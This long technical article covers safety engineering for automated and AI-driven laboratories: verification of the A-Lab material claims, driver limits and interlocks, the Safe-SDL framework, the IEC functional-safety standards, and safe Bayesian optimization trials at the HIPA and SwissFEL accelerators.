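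The correction's identifications are better supported than the original article's, because people have now examined every pattern using the full data and reviewers have checked their work. It is reasonable to accept that most of the 36 powders contain the intended elements in roughly the intended arrangement. The correction does not establish that the metals are ordered as predicted. Where the metals are as similar as tin and antimony, the same X-ray pattern cannot show their order, however carefully people analyze it.

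Neutron scattering might distinguish metals that X-rays cannot, because neutrons scatter from atomic nuclei instead of electrons. Earlier researchers had used it to tell nickel from zinc and cobalt in one of the phosphate families on the A-Lab's list. Measuring the powder's composition is another check. The A-Lab's staff did this for a failed synthesis, where an electron microscope found 0.37 phosphorus atoms per metal atom instead of the expected 0.66, a sign that some of the phosphate had evaporated. Leeman and colleagues wanted composition measurements for the claimed successes as well. These measurements work best on pure samples, because in a powder that is only half target, the reading is an average over everything present.

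Leeman and colleagues' other recommendations can also be used as laboratory rules. Anyone who claims a new material should state how it is new and give evidence for that difference. The analysis should fit known compounds and leftover starting materials to the same pattern, and accept the new compound only if it fits better. A person should look at the measured and calculated curves as well as the $R_{wp}$ value, because a missing peak that would disprove the claim may hardly change the number. They admit that if every pattern has to wait for an expert, a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one.

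### Whether the same errors persist

The 2026 experiment by Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida suggests that software ignoring disorder would still often be wrong. They chose 34 three-element compounds that the large databases list as stable or nearly stable, melted the ingredients together in an electric arc, and took X-ray patterns of the results. People did the work and judged disorder by fitting ordered and disordered models to the data.

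Six of the 34 targets formed a structure that a database had predicted to be stable, and two more formed a different ordered structure. Ten formed disordered relatives of the predicted structure, and one formed another kind of disordered mixture. Eleven separated into several compounds, and four patterns remained unresolved. Under a strict standard that required a predicted, ordered and previously unreported compound, the group counted three successes: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. This 9% success rate is closer to Leeman and colleagues' figure for the A-Lab than to the A-Lab's own. The similarity may be partly chance, because the two experiments used different chemistry and heating methods.

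The catalogue check for novelty failed again. Three of the compounds that formed were already in the literature, which the group found only in a second, more thorough search. One of them, YSnCu, is in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, yet the Materials Project labels it "theoretical", the label the A-Lab had used to choose its targets. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe two similar cases. A later test of 16 database targets reported seven syntheses, but six were of known compounds, and a generative model proposed a tantalum chromium oxide whose disordered form chemists had made in 1971.

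High success rates under the strict standard are possible. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed with the predicted order and had not been reported before. The targets came from a single chemical family that chemists understand well, and the researchers calculated the stability of the competing compounds in each system themselves instead of taking the values from a public database.

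A simple screen before synthesis can remove some of the doubtful targets. Di Gianluca and colleagues compared their results with the predictions of a model that estimates the probability of disorder from the chemical formula alone. The model gave more than 50% for nine of the ten targets that formed disordered relatives, and 18 to 20% for the three new compounds. A high estimate is a good reason to arrange, before synthesis, a measurement that can distinguish the ordered and disordered structures, and to fit the disordered structure first. Low estimates do not guarantee success, since several targets with estimates of 3% or less broke up into mixtures.

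## Setting hard limits and interlocks outside the optimizer

Even a sound score reaches the optimizer only after a run is over. Adding a penalty for overheating to the cost function therefore cannot prevent the first instance, because the penalty applies only once the vessel has overheated. Nobody can predict which setting a black-box search will try next, so the limits must hold for every setting it could try, and they must be placed where the optimizer cannot change them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) applies the same rule to planning software of any ability, which should be "physically unable to override a safety interlock".

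An interlock is a device or circuit that blocks or stops an action when it senses a dangerous condition, regardless of what the controlling software commands. It is the last of several layers of protection, and in a well-run laboratory it seldom activates because earlier, less disruptive layers catch most mistakes. Together, the layers enforce the operating envelope, the written set of conditions within which the laboratory may run.

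The number of layers worth building depends on what can go wrong. In chemistry and materials science, the main risks are toxic emissions, fires and explosions, according to the 2025 review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, and the small quantities in most self-driving laboratories limit the scale of most incidents. Small quantities provide less protection in biology, since an escaped organism can multiply.

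### Range, rate and duty limits in the driver

A driver is the software that turns a command such as "heat to 80 °C" into signals for one device. A limit in the driver applies to every program that uses the device, including an optimizer, a student's script and a language-model agent. *PUDA* (2026), a system that connects AI agents to laboratory hardware, sets its main boundary at the driver. People review the device-control code before an experiment. During the experiment, an agent can choose a named command and supply the numbers, but it cannot rewrite that code.

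The maximum and minimum in the driver need more care than they would for a human user, because optimizers tend to try values at or near the limits. An engineer who enters a generous maximum, assuming nobody will use it, has in effect approved it. The jagged rubidium ramps jumped from one end of the allowed range to the other, and the agents that tuned a rubidium trap in China settled close to the hardware's upper limits. If the score keeps improving as a control goes up, the best permitted value is the maximum. Exploration also leads to the limits, since a surrogate model is usually least certain far from past runs, often at the ends of the range. If a random search draws 16 settings evenly across their ranges, 81% of the draws have at least one setting within 5% of an end. With 63 settings, nearly all of them do.

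Range limits are not enough, because a device may tolerate a value briefly but not continuously, or tolerate two values but not a sudden jump between them. For a control such as the current $x$ in a coil, the driver can enforce three conditions:

$$x_{\min}\le x(t)\le x_{\max},\qquad \left|\frac{dx}{dt}\right|\le r,\qquad \frac{1}{W}\int_{t-W}^{t}x(s)^2\,ds\le x_{\text{cont}}^2.$$

The second is a rate limit. Switching off 60 amperes within a millisecond in a 10-millihenry coil generates 600 volts, which may destroy the electronics even though every current in the sequence was permitted. The third is a duty limit. A coil heats in proportion to the square of the current, so one that can carry $x_{\text{cont}}=20$ amperes indefinitely heats nine times as fast at 60 and can stay there for at most a ninth of the time. The averaging window $W$ has to be shorter than the time the coil takes to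 overheat. Tracking must also continue from one run to the next, because a search may repeat an individually harmless pulse every ten seconds for hours.

When a command breaks a limit, the driver can refuse it or change it to the nearest permitted value. Changing it silently is worse, because the optimizer would record a score for settings the apparatus never used, and the surrogate model would learn from that false pairing. If the driver changes a command, it should return the value it applied.

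### Forbidden combinations

A device driver has information only about its own device. At the Hein Lab, a self-driving chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia, the glass door of a powder-dosing device has broken more than once because a programmer forgot to include the command that opens it. The robot arm's firmware can block commands that would drive the arm into the ground, but it cannot check whether a door on another machine is open.

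*RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that enforces rules across devices. The rules came from three months of recorded commands, the laboratory's scripts and its researchers. Eleven are general, such as not closing a door while an arm is inside. Four are specific to the Hein Lab, such as putting a stopper on a container before it goes into the centrifuge. The program intercepts each command and checks it against the rules and a record of the laboratory's state. If the command breaks a rule, the program stops the experiment. Otherwise the command runs, and the program then reads the devices' new state and stops the experiment if that state is not the expected one.

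To test the tool, a collaborator played an inexperienced programmer and made 16 unsafe changes to experiment scripts, mostly by altering coordinates or deleting or reordering commands. The scripts ran on a mock-up with cheaper robot arms and cardboard or toy instruments. The tool caught eight of the changes at first, 12 after the group modified it, and 13 with a collision simulator added. The 12 included all six changes that could have broken expensive equipment. Wattoo and colleagues warn against reading these figures as the detection rate in real use, because the test was small.

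In each of the following failures, the rule was sound but the recorded state was wrong or incomplete. Two arms from different manufacturers collided without an alarm because the tool had no common coordinate system for comparing their positions. Converting both arms' coordinates to one system gave an average error of three centimeters, so the group kept the coordinate systems separate and either let only one arm move at a time or put a software-defined wall between them. A glass vial hit the platform because the program had treated an arm holding a vial as no longer than an empty one. Another arm never picked up its vial, and the experiment went on without it because the gripper had no sensor to show that it was empty. One arm silently skipped a position it could not reach, which could have sent it into the obstacle that the position was meant to avoid.

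Settings that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination. Range limits on 16 controls still allow all 65,536 combinations of minimum and maximum settings, including the one with every control at its maximum. For example, if two pumps may each deliver up to 60 milliliters into a 100-milliliter flask, together they can overfill it. Adding the constraint $V_1+V_2\le 100$, where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the volumes delivered in milliliters, prevents this. It makes sense to give the optimizer the same constraint so that it doesn't waste trials, as long as something outside the optimizer enforces it.

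The control program in *La Agente Óptima* (2026), a system for running a chemistry robot with AI agents, refuses to start a campaign until a technician has completed the setup. It rejects a robot with no vials and checks the holders, capacities and positions against the live configuration. The technician can complete the setup only at the computer beside the robot, so a remote agent cannot certify it. These checks are useful, but they are software and can share faults with the rest of the system's software.

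### Checking a run before it starts

Rules on single commands can miss a problem that develops over a sequence. Software can simulate the whole sequence first, as Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026) at Google did with a commercial pipetting robot in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*. Their software keeps a model of every well, tip and lid. Before each block of commands, it copies the model, runs the block on the copy and rejects the block if it would draw from an empty well, overflow a full one or cause a collision.

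In one experiment, a language-model agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The row of tips was at least 72.0 millimeters long, but the trough was only 71.2 millimeters, so the simulation rejected the move. The agent switched to mixing with seven tips, which formed a row of 63.0 millimeters, and left the eighth outside.

That workaround led to an error that the simulation could not catch. Mixing left a film of concentrated dye inside the seven tips, and the film later washed into the wells, adding 4.9 microliters to an intended 12. The eighth tip had stayed dry, so its correct deliveries looked like a fault. The agent found the cause after the run by leaving a different tip dry and seeing the apparent fault move to it. A simulation can catch only errors that its model represents, and this model tracked volumes but not films on plastic. The extra 41% of food dye spoiled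 a measurement, but the same error with a reactive chemical might have been dangerous. Delley and colleagues also describe rules against hazardous mixtures, but all their case studies used dye and water, so they did not seriously test those rules.

A thorough check may be slow. The rules at the Hein Lab added about 0.03 seconds per command, but the collision simulator added about two seconds and more than doubled the running time, mainly because of its graphical display. *AEGIS* (2026), which checks protocols for a widely used type of pipetting robot, makes checking more efficient by screening with a lightweight model first and following up with a more capable one. It also monitors the physical run separately, because code errors and execution failures leave different traces.

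### Monitoring the run

A monitor compares what is happening with what should be happening. It can catch faults that the commands do not reveal, such as a leaking tube, a failed pump or a dropped vial. It needs evidence from the apparatus, because confirmation that the software sent a command does not show that anything moved.

*UniLabOS* (2025), an operating system for automated laboratories from a group of Chinese institutions, includes a hardware test of such a monitor. The apparatus passed a current through water to produce gas, and dissolved solids in the water could damage its catalyst at high current. When a sensor measured 1,965 parts per million of dissolved solids, a separate computer switched the power supply from a constant 1.5 amperes to a constant 1.82 volts. The current fell to about 0.69 amperes, and the supply returned to constant current after the water recovered. The computer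 received readings directly from the sensor, so it could keep controlling the supply if the laboratory lost its outside network connection.

The response was to reduce the current. In many experiments, a gentler state is safer than a complete stop. Wattoo and colleagues point out that halting a robot arm can leave it holding a volatile liquid where someone may walk into it. Stopping a stirrer along with a heater can let unmixed reagents build up. The operating envelope should therefore specify the safe state for each stage of a procedure, and someone should test that the apparatus reaches it.

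A monitor can respond only to hazards its sensors detect. *PREVENT* (2025) explains that the laser scanners and force sensors on mobile laboratory robots do not detect small hazards such as vials, spills and contaminated gloves, so a robot may drop a vial and carry on. Cameras can cover some of this gap. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), from Liverpool, combined color, depth and infrared cameras with an AI model that looks for fires, missing protective equipment and people who may have collapsed. On data from a laboratory with three mobile robots, the system scored 97% for spotting possible hazards and 95% for deciding what to do. It is valuable for hazards that have no dedicated sensor, but its errors are a good reason not to make it the only protection against fire.

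Too many alarms can also lead people to stop using a monitor. A second Vancouver laboratory told Wattoo and colleagues that it no longer used its safety sensors because of false alarms and malfunctions. Monitors that call a person also add delay. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes how work at the A-Lab in Berkeley halts when a rack jams or a sample spills at night, and a sleeping student gets a message, logs in and looks through the cameras. This works because the halted equipment can wait, but a reaction that is heating itself needs a faster response.

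### The Safe-SDL framework

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a framework published in February 2026 by researchers at several Chinese institutions, arranges these layers into one design and gives them a mathematical form. It starts from the state $x$ of the laboratory, a list that includes temperatures, pressures, robot positions, stocks of material and progress through the procedure. The operating envelope is the set of states that satisfy every constraint:

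$$\mathcal{C}=\{x : c_i(x)\le 0,\ i=1,\dots,m\}.$$

For a vessel that must stay below 150 °C, one constraint is $c_1=T-150$. Others can cover incompatible chemicals, areas a robot arm must not enter, or the required order of steps. *Safe-SDL* calls the set of conditions these constraints allow an operational design domain, a term from automated driving.

Being inside the envelope now does not guarantee staying there. A vessel at 149 °C meets the constraint even if it is warming fast. The framework therefore adds a control barrier function $h(x)$, which is positive inside the safe region and zero on its boundary, together with a rule about how fast $h$ may fall:

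$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge -\gamma\,h(x).$$

Far from the limit, $h$ is large and the state may approach quickly, but the permitted speed shrinks toward zero as the state gets closer. A state that starts inside the limit and obeys the rule stays inside, because $h$ never drops below $h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$, which is always positive.

A filter between the planning software and the hardware enforces the rule. It predicts the effect of a command $u$ using a model of the form $dx/dt=f(x)+g(x)u$, where $f$ describes how the system's state $x$ changes without control and $g$ describes how strongly the control acts on it. The filter then picks the command closest to the one it received from all those that satisfy the rule, so a safe command passes through unchanged.

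*Safe-SDL* also puts each operation through a staged transaction before and during execution:

1. The planner creates a request for a change of state, and the system logs it.
2. The system locks the devices involved and reads their current state.
3. A simulation runs the whole path to the new state, including the moments in between.
4. The software tests that path against the envelope and the barrier function.
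5. The hardware carries out the operation, with an automatic stop if the readings depart from the prediction.
6. Sensors confirm the final state, and the system releases the devices.

A failed test or execution leads to an abort and a "rollback", a term from databases, where a program can undo a half-finished change. Laboratory steps such as mixing two liquids can't be undone, so rollback there can often only bring the equipment to a safe state.

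Parts of this design have run on real hardware. Delley and colleagues, citing *Safe-SDL*, applied its idea of machine-checkable limits in their simulation check on the pipetting robot. *UniLabOS* records a transfer of material only after the device confirms it, along with a sensor where there is one. The complete framework is still a proposal, and *Safe-SDL*, marked Version 1.0, leaves deployment results to later versions.

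*Safe-SDL* presents one intervention as documented and connects it with UniLabOS. An AI planner proposed injecting a catalyst all at once, a simulation predicted a spike to 300 °C, and the planner switched to adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes. This account is best read as an illustration, because *Safe-SDL* does not identify the reaction and *UniLabOS* reports neither a barrier function nor a prevented thermal runaway. The shared acronym CRUTD also makes the two systems look more similar than they are. In *Safe-SDL* it stands for the stages Create, Read, Undergo, Test and Do, while in *UniLabOS* it stands for Create, Read, Update, Transfer and Delete, which are operations for tracking materials.

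Barrier functions are an established method, and engineers have used them on robots outside the laboratory, whose equations of motion are well known. The filter's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model, and a self-driving laboratory often studies mixtures whose behavior nobody knows yet.

### A heated vessel with a barrier filter

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that model. Suppose that a vessel must stay below 150 °C in a room at 25 °C. It loses heat at a rate that lowers its temperature by $0.01(T-25)$ °C per second, and the heater at full power raises it by 2 °C per second. With $u$ as the fraction of full power,

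$$\frac{dT}{dt}=2u-0.01(T-25).$$

At constant full power, the vessel would settle at 225 °C. It would heat from 140 to 150 °C in about 12 seconds, too fast for a person to read an alert and log in.

Take $h=150-T$ and $\gamma=0.02$ per second. The filter then allows warming of at most $0.02(150-T)$ °C per second, which means

$$2u\le 0.02(150-T)+0.01(T-25).$$

At 140 °C, the allowed warming is 0.2 °C per second and heat loss is 1.15 °C per second, so the heater may supply up to 1.35 °C per second. If the optimizer sets the heater to full power, the filter cuts it to 67.5%. The filter starts reducing full power at 75 °C, and the temperature then slowly approaches 150 °C without reaching it.

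Now suppose that the mixture reacts and adds 0.5 °C per second, which the model does not include. The filter still allows as much heating as before, so while the optimizer keeps asking for full power, the true rate is

$$\frac{dT}{dt}=0.02(150-T)+0.5.$$

This reaches zero at 175 °C, 25 degrees over the limit. At that temperature, the filter still runs the heater at 50% because its model predicts that the vessel is cooling. The overshoot equals the extra heating divided by $\gamma$. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.1 reduces the overshoot to 5 degrees, but the filter then allows full power until about 142 °C.

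A separate cutout that switches the heater off at 150 °C solves this problem. Without the heater, the vessel loses 1.25 °C per second and gains 0.5 from the reaction, so it cools. But real reactions usually speed up as they get hotter. If this one adds 0.5 °C per second at 150 °C and that rate doubles with every 10 °C rise, the filtered vessel keeps getting hotter. Switching off the heater then helps only below about 165 °C. Above that, the reaction produces heat faster than the vessel loses it, and the laboratory needs active cooling or a way to stop the reaction, as well as a relief valve for the pressure.

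The filter's limit also needs to be below the cutout's trip temperature. If the filter aims for 150 °C and the cutout trips at 145 °C, an optimizer that keeps requesting full power will trip the cutout during ordinary operation. Setting the filter to 140 °C and the cutout to 145 °C leaves a 5 °C margin. With the steady 0.5 °C per second of extra heat, the vessel would pass 145 °C while warming at 0.4 °C per second. If the heater takes five seconds to respond, the temperature rises by at most another 2 °C.

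Installing a weaker heater may be simpler. One that heats the vessel by at most 1.25 °C per second could not take it past 150 °C by itself, whatever command the software sent. *Safe-SDL* recommends limiting the available energy in this way for materials synthesis, where some processes exceed 3,000 kelvins within milliseconds. The drawback is slower heating, and an unexpected reaction can still add heat.

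### What makes an interlock independent

The cutout protects the vessel only if it doesn't share the fault that caused the filter to fail. Suppose there is no reaction, but the temperature sensor reads 10 degrees low. With the filter's limit at 150 °C, the vessel settles at 155 while the screen displays 145. A cutout set to trip at 150 would not trip if it used the same sensor, because it would also receive 145. A second sensor solves this, provided the two cannot fail together, for example by slipping out of the same holder.

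The circuit needs the same separation, so the cutout should open a second switch in the heater's power line instead of sending commands to the heater's relay. If the relay's contacts weld shut, the heater stays at full power whatever the filter or cutout commands, but the second switch can still turn it off. The cutout should also be wired so that a broken wire or a loss of power turns the heater off.

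International standards for functional safety, meaning safety that depends on equipment acting correctly when needed, turn these ideas into requirements. IEC 61508 is the general standard, and IEC 61511 adapts it for the process industries. They grade a protective function by how often it may fail when needed. At safety integrity level 1, it may fail between once in 10 and once in 100 demands, at level 2 between once in 100 and once in 1,000, and at level 3 between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000. IEC 61511 lets a plant claim no more than a tenfold reduction in risk from an ordinary control system, unless engineers build that system to the safety standard. By that reasoning, software limits and filters deserve only modest credit for reducing risk, even when their mathematics is sophisticated.

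The standards also require a written specification for each protective function, stating what it senses, at what value it trips, how fast it acts and what the safe state is. Engineers must show that a failure of the ordinary controls cannot disable the function. They must also control changes and bypasses, and periodically test the complete function from sensor to final switch.

The testing matters because a failed cutout looks like a working one until it has to act. If a cutout fails silently about once in 50 years and someone tests it every year, the chance that it is broken at a random moment is roughly $0.02\times 1/2$, or 1%. If nobody tests it for ten years, the average chance over that period is about 10%, which is about the limit for level 1.

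These grades apply to functions that have to act no more than about once a year. An optimizer that repeatedly pushes into the limit breaks this assumption. The contacts wear out sooner, and a silent failure leads to an accident on one of the next runs, before the annual test can reveal it. The filter and the driver limits should therefore keep trips rare, and every trip should pause the search until someone has found the cause.

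The law may not require a research laboratory to follow these industrial standards, but the same questions apply to it. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics*, published in 2026, expects a laboratory that runs unattended to have a formal safety case (a written argument, with evidence, that the risks are acceptable) and documented limits and stop functions that someone has validated.

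### Accidents and near misses

Many of the published cases from automated laboratories are minor. Glass doors broke at the Hein Lab, and a researcher there described driving the robot arm into nearby equipment. The A-Lab has had jams and spills. *Safe-SDL* lists more serious types, including reactions that overwhelmed the cooling after an AI system recommended the conditions, and incompatible mixtures that resulted from mistaken materials. It gives no places, dates or consequences for these, so outsiders cannot check them or learn much from them.

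It describes a failure in which an AI-directed synthesis produced its intended product together with a ring-shaped by-product of the same mass. The mass spectrometer could not tell them apart, so the system continued to the next steps and ended with a complex mixture. Nobody was hurt, but the later steps relied on a false record of what was in the flask. The remedy was to add a second measurement that works differently, nuclear magnetic resonance. A temperature cutout needs its own sensor for the same reason.

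A shortage of published accident reports does not show that accidents are rare. *A Methodology for Dynamic Assessment of Laboratory Safety by SEM-SD* (2021) notes that there was no authoritative database of laboratory accidents and near misses. It cites more than 260 accidents in American chemical laboratories since 2001, most of them with casualties. Those figures cover laboratories in general and give no accident rate for automated ones.

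Ignoring a warning can also lead to an accident in a conventional laboratory. *A new approach for explosion accident prevention in chemical research laboratories*, from 2022, examines an explosion at a university. The day before, people had noticed electrostatic sparks in ungrounded metal equipment several times. One sign was a cracking sound inside a pressure vessel when someone pressed the button on a digital gauge. Nobody investigated the cause, and work continued. The article recommends stopping all work after a high-risk near miss until an investigation is complete.

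An automated laboratory can easily repeat this mistake, because its software is good at restarting after a fault. In *La Agente Óptima*, the control program automatically restarts a campaign after a fault that is probably temporary, such as a sensor that stopped responding, but not after one that would recur in the same way. Two independent budgets limit these restarts.

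## Searching safely when the limits are not known in advance

A driver can enforce a limit only if somebody knows its value. A coil's data sheet gives its maximum current, but the magnet settings at which a particle beam starts to strike its pipe aren't on any data sheet, because they depend on the beam's intensity, the other magnets and small errors in the machine's construction. Operators know how much stray beam an accelerator tolerates. Monitors along the pipe measure the loss, and an interlock stops the beam when a reading is too high. But nobody can say in advance which settings will trigger the interlock, so a search has to locate them by approaching that limit.

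How carefully a search must approach an unknown limit depends on when the limit has to hold. Constrained optimization requires only the final answer to respect the limits, while safe optimization requires every trial to respect them, at least with high probability. Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction for chemical engineering in *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development*.

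Constrained optimization is enough when a violation only spoils a batch. A common method multiplies a setting's expected improvement by the probability that it meets the limits. A setting with a 40% chance of breaking a limit keeps 60% of its score, so it may still be chosen for the next trial. That risk is unacceptable if a violation damages the equipment. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) also describes an intermediate approach that allows a fixed budget of violations. One experiment may need more than one approach, for example when a purity requirement applies only to the final recipe but a pressure limit applies to every trial.

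### Building the safe set

Safe Bayesian optimization adds models of the limits to the model of the score. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, tested a version of it on two machines at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. The loop runs as follows:

1. Operators supply a setting that they know to be safe. The machine runs it and measures the score and every limited quantity.
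2. The software fits a Gaussian-process surrogate to each limited quantity.
3. For every untried setting, it adds a multiple of the surrogate's standard deviation to the predicted value. The result is an upper confidence bound, a cautious estimate of how high the quantity might go.
4. It keeps only the settings for which every bound stays below its limit by a chosen margin. These settings form the safe set.
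5. It picks a trial from the safe set, runs it and updates all the models.

To put different limits on one scale, Kirschner and colleagues expressed each signal as $g_i=(\text{signal}_i-\text{limit}_i)/\text{limit}_i$, which is $-1$ when the signal is zero and 0 at the limit. After $t$ trials, the safe set is

$$S_t=\left\{x:\ \max_i\left[\mu_i(x)+\beta\,\sigma_i(x)\right]\le-\tau\right\},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the prediction and standard deviation for limit $i$, $\beta$ is the number of standard deviations added, and $\tau$ is the margin. The margin is necessary because the model predicts an average level, and a noisy reading can exceed the limit when the average does not. Users choose the margin to suit their system. Kirschner and colleagues set it at 10%, except in an earlier configuration described below.

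The safe set grows when a trial near its edge shows that losses there are lower than the bound assumed. A search based only on the best score might never test the edge, so the software first finds the most promising setting while ignoring the limits. If that setting is safe, the machine runs it. Otherwise, the software finds two safe settings, the most promising one and the one closest to the setting it ruled out. It runs the second if the limits there are more uncertain than the score at the first. The exploratory trials therefore test the part of the boundary nearest the promising settings that the machine can't yet run.

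### One decision, worked through

Suppose the model predicts a beam loss of 60% of the trip level for some setting, with a standard deviation of 15%. The two-deviation bound is $60+2\times15=90\%$. A rule that requires this bound to be at most 95% ($\tau=0.05$) allows the trial. If the prediction is 70% with the same standard deviation, the bound is 100% and the rule excludes the trial.

Suppose the model is overconfident and gives a standard deviation of 5% when the true figure is 15%. The bound for the second setting shrinks to 80%, and the rule wrongly admits it. The model puts the chance of a trip at about one in a billion, but the real chance is about 2.3%. The trial would probably still end well, giving the operators no reason to suspect the model. But the rule would go on to admit settings with predictions of up to 85%, and at 85% the real chance of a trip is 16%.

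Even if the standard deviation is accurate, the risk accumulates over repeated trials. A trial with a prediction of 65% just passes the rule and has about a 1% chance of causing a trip. Fifty such trials, if their errors are independent, have a 39% chance of causing at least one. A safety guarantee for a whole campaign therefore needs a wider bound than one for a single trial.

The growth of the safe set is also easy to calculate for a single control. Assume that untested settings have a predicted loss equal to the trip level, with a standard deviation just as large, so that the rule refuses everything nobody has measured. Use the same correlation formula as in the condensate search, with a correlation length, or length scale, of 20% of the control's range. If the safe start gives a loss of 40% and measurement noise is negligible, a setting whose correlation with the start is $K$ is safe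 when

$$-0.6K+2\sqrt{1-K^2}\le-0.05.$$

This requires $K$ to be at least 0.964, so the safe set reaches only 3.8% of the range to either side. If a second trial 3% away gives a loss of 45%, the edge on that side moves out to about 9%.

### When the length scale is wrong

These distances depend on the length scale. If it were 50% instead of 20%, the first measurement alone would admit settings up to 9.5% away.

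Kirschner and colleagues show the consequence in an artificial one-dimensional problem, using length scales of 10%, 20% and 50% of the range. The shortest made the safe set grow in small steps. With the longest, the model labelled a region as safe after the first measurement, although part of it was beyond the limit, and the search then ran an unsafe trial there. The data could not have prevented this, because a single measurement cannot show how quickly the loss changes.

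A violation can also leave the search stuck, because once the model is updated with the bad reading, it may classify every setting within reach as unsafe. Kirschner and colleagues suggest going back to an earlier safe setting and restarting with a shorter length scale. They also had the software plot the predicted safe region during the search, one direction at a time, so that people who knew the machine could check it and catch the problem sooner. This is useful oversight because an operator who can't explain a discovered procedure may still know that a magnet should not move as far as the plot allows.

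### Step limits and trust regions

A simpler precaution is to keep each change small. A trust region limits how far the next trial can be from the best settings so far, while a step limit restricts how far it can be from the previous trial. A trust region alone can still allow large steps. If it extends 20% of the range either way, two successive trials at opposite edges differ by 40% of the range.

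In the condensate experiment at the Australian National University, Wigley and colleagues used a trust region, which they called a "leash", set at 20% of each parameter's range around the last best settings. If each of 16 parameters can move 20% either way, the leash confines the next trial to less than a millionth of the total volume. When the software tried very different settings, the apparatus almost always produced no atoms. All such runs received the same fixed bad score, which gave the surrogate no information about which direction led back to a cold cloud. The leash kept trials where scores still varied, and because it moved with the best result, the search could still eventually reach the whole space.

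That leash solved a technical problem and wasn't needed for safety, but accelerator operators use similar bounds to protect equipment. SuperKEKB, a collider in Japan, continuously injects particles into two storage rings, and a badly aimed injection can force the machine to dump its beam. Kato and Mitsuka (2025), in *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization*, tuned three injection settings within small ranges around their current values. After 40 trials, the software moved the ranges to the best result and started again. It also split every change into steps of at most 0.0015 millimeters or milliradians.

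Six of the twelve tuning sessions in late 2024 improved the injection by more than its normal fluctuation. One raised the share of particles captured from 54.5% to 68.4%, which allowed the highest positron current the collider had reached. No search caused a beam dump, which is encouraging, but a tool that caused one in every ten sessions would still have a 28% chance of causing none in twelve. The method contains no model of the limits, so its safety depends on the operators' experience that losses do not rise suddenly within a small enough box, and they chose the size of the box by hand.

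### The trials at HIPA and SwissFEL

Kirschner and colleagues combined the safe set with a step limit. Their main method first samples a small neighborhood around the best setting, with two trials per parameter, to estimate which direction improves the score. It then runs ten trials along a line in that direction, none of which may be more than 10% of the range from the current best setting. Searching along lines also avoids computing a safe set over all the parameters at once.

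The High Intensity Proton Accelerator, or HIPA, produces a beam with more than a megawatt of power. The software adjusted quadrupoles, magnets that focus the beam, to lower a score that was a weighted sum of about 60 loss readings. It had to stay within 224 limits on losses, currents and temperatures. Where a monitor had a warning level below its trip level, the group used the warning level as the limit, so a small violation did not necessarily stop the beam.

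For comparison, the group ran the Nelder–Mead simplex search, an evolutionary method called CMA-ES, and their own line search without its safety rules. The first experiment used a weak beam and five magnets, which the group had deliberately set badly. The second used the full beam and 16 magnets, and started from the normal settings.

| Experiment | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weak beam, 5 magnets | Nelder–Mead | Violations at steps 2–4, interlock at step 12 |
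| Weak beam, 5 magnets | Line search without safety rules | Interlock at step 19 |
| Weak beam, 5 magnets | CMA-ES | Violation at step 12, no interlock |
| Weak beam, 5 magnets | Safe line searches | No interlock |
| Full beam, 16 magnets | CMA-ES | Interlock, stopped after 50 steps |
| Full beam, 16 magnets | Safe search, one magnet at a time | Interlock, stopped after 110 steps |
| Full beam, 16 magnets | Safe search in the estimated best direction | Two runs, no interlock |

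With the weak beam, CMA-ES and all the safe methods reached a similarly low loss, so searching safely did not make the result much worse. A safe search without the step limit took about one and a half times as long, because the accelerator's feedback systems needed longer to settle after large changes.

The interlock during a safe search deserves the most attention. For the full-beam runs, the group had used an earlier configuration with no margin and a single model for the largest of the 224 signals. That maximum has a kink wherever one signal overtakes another, which breaks the model's assumption of smoothness. Kirschner and colleagues suspect that either this or a noisy monitor very close to its limit triggered the interlock. They also added only one standard deviation to the prediction in their experiments. Even if the model is right, the true average exceeds that bound at 16% of settings.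 Separate models for the signals, a margin and a wider bound are all sensible corrections, but the published runs with 16 magnets did not include them.

The interlock also cut off the beam before the monitors could register the violation, so the software had no value to learn from. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* describes several ways to handle such missing values, including a fixed penalty, a model that classifies settings as likely to fail, and an artificial data point based on a pessimistic prediction. A fixed penalty is the easiest, but it creates an abrupt jump that a smooth surrogate model fits badly.

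At SwissFEL, an X-ray laser driven by an electron accelerator, the task was to strengthen the light pulses by adjusting target positions for the beam. The published text puts the number of positions at ten, but a figure caption puts it at 24. Kirschner and colleagues merged 16 loss monitors into one limit and observed no losses during the search. Nothing came near the limit, so the trial provides little evidence about safety. All three methods ended with similar pulses, but the trial does support the step limit, because without it the intensity often dropped during the search, which would disturb any scientist using the laser at the time.

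The trials show that a model of the limits can reduce interruptions without giving up much performance. Each method was run only once or twice, so the trials cannot show how often a safe search will fail.

### What the guarantee assumes

In theory, safe Bayesian optimization guarantees, with a chosen probability, that no trial will break a limit. The guarantee holds only if the starting point is safe, sensors measure every quantity that matters, the noise behaves as the model assumes, and the limits stay fixed during the search. It also requires a bound on how sharply the limited quantity can vary with the settings.

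That last requirement causes the most trouble. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) explains that the correct number of standard deviations depends on a mathematical norm of the unknown function. The norm roughly measures how irregular the function is relative to the chosen correlation formula. Engineers have no established way to bound it from what they know about a machine, so most implementations use a fixed number such as 2, and the guarantee no longer applies. In the underlying experiments, reported in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), 2,862 out of 10,000 simulated searches with this shortcut broke the limit at least once.

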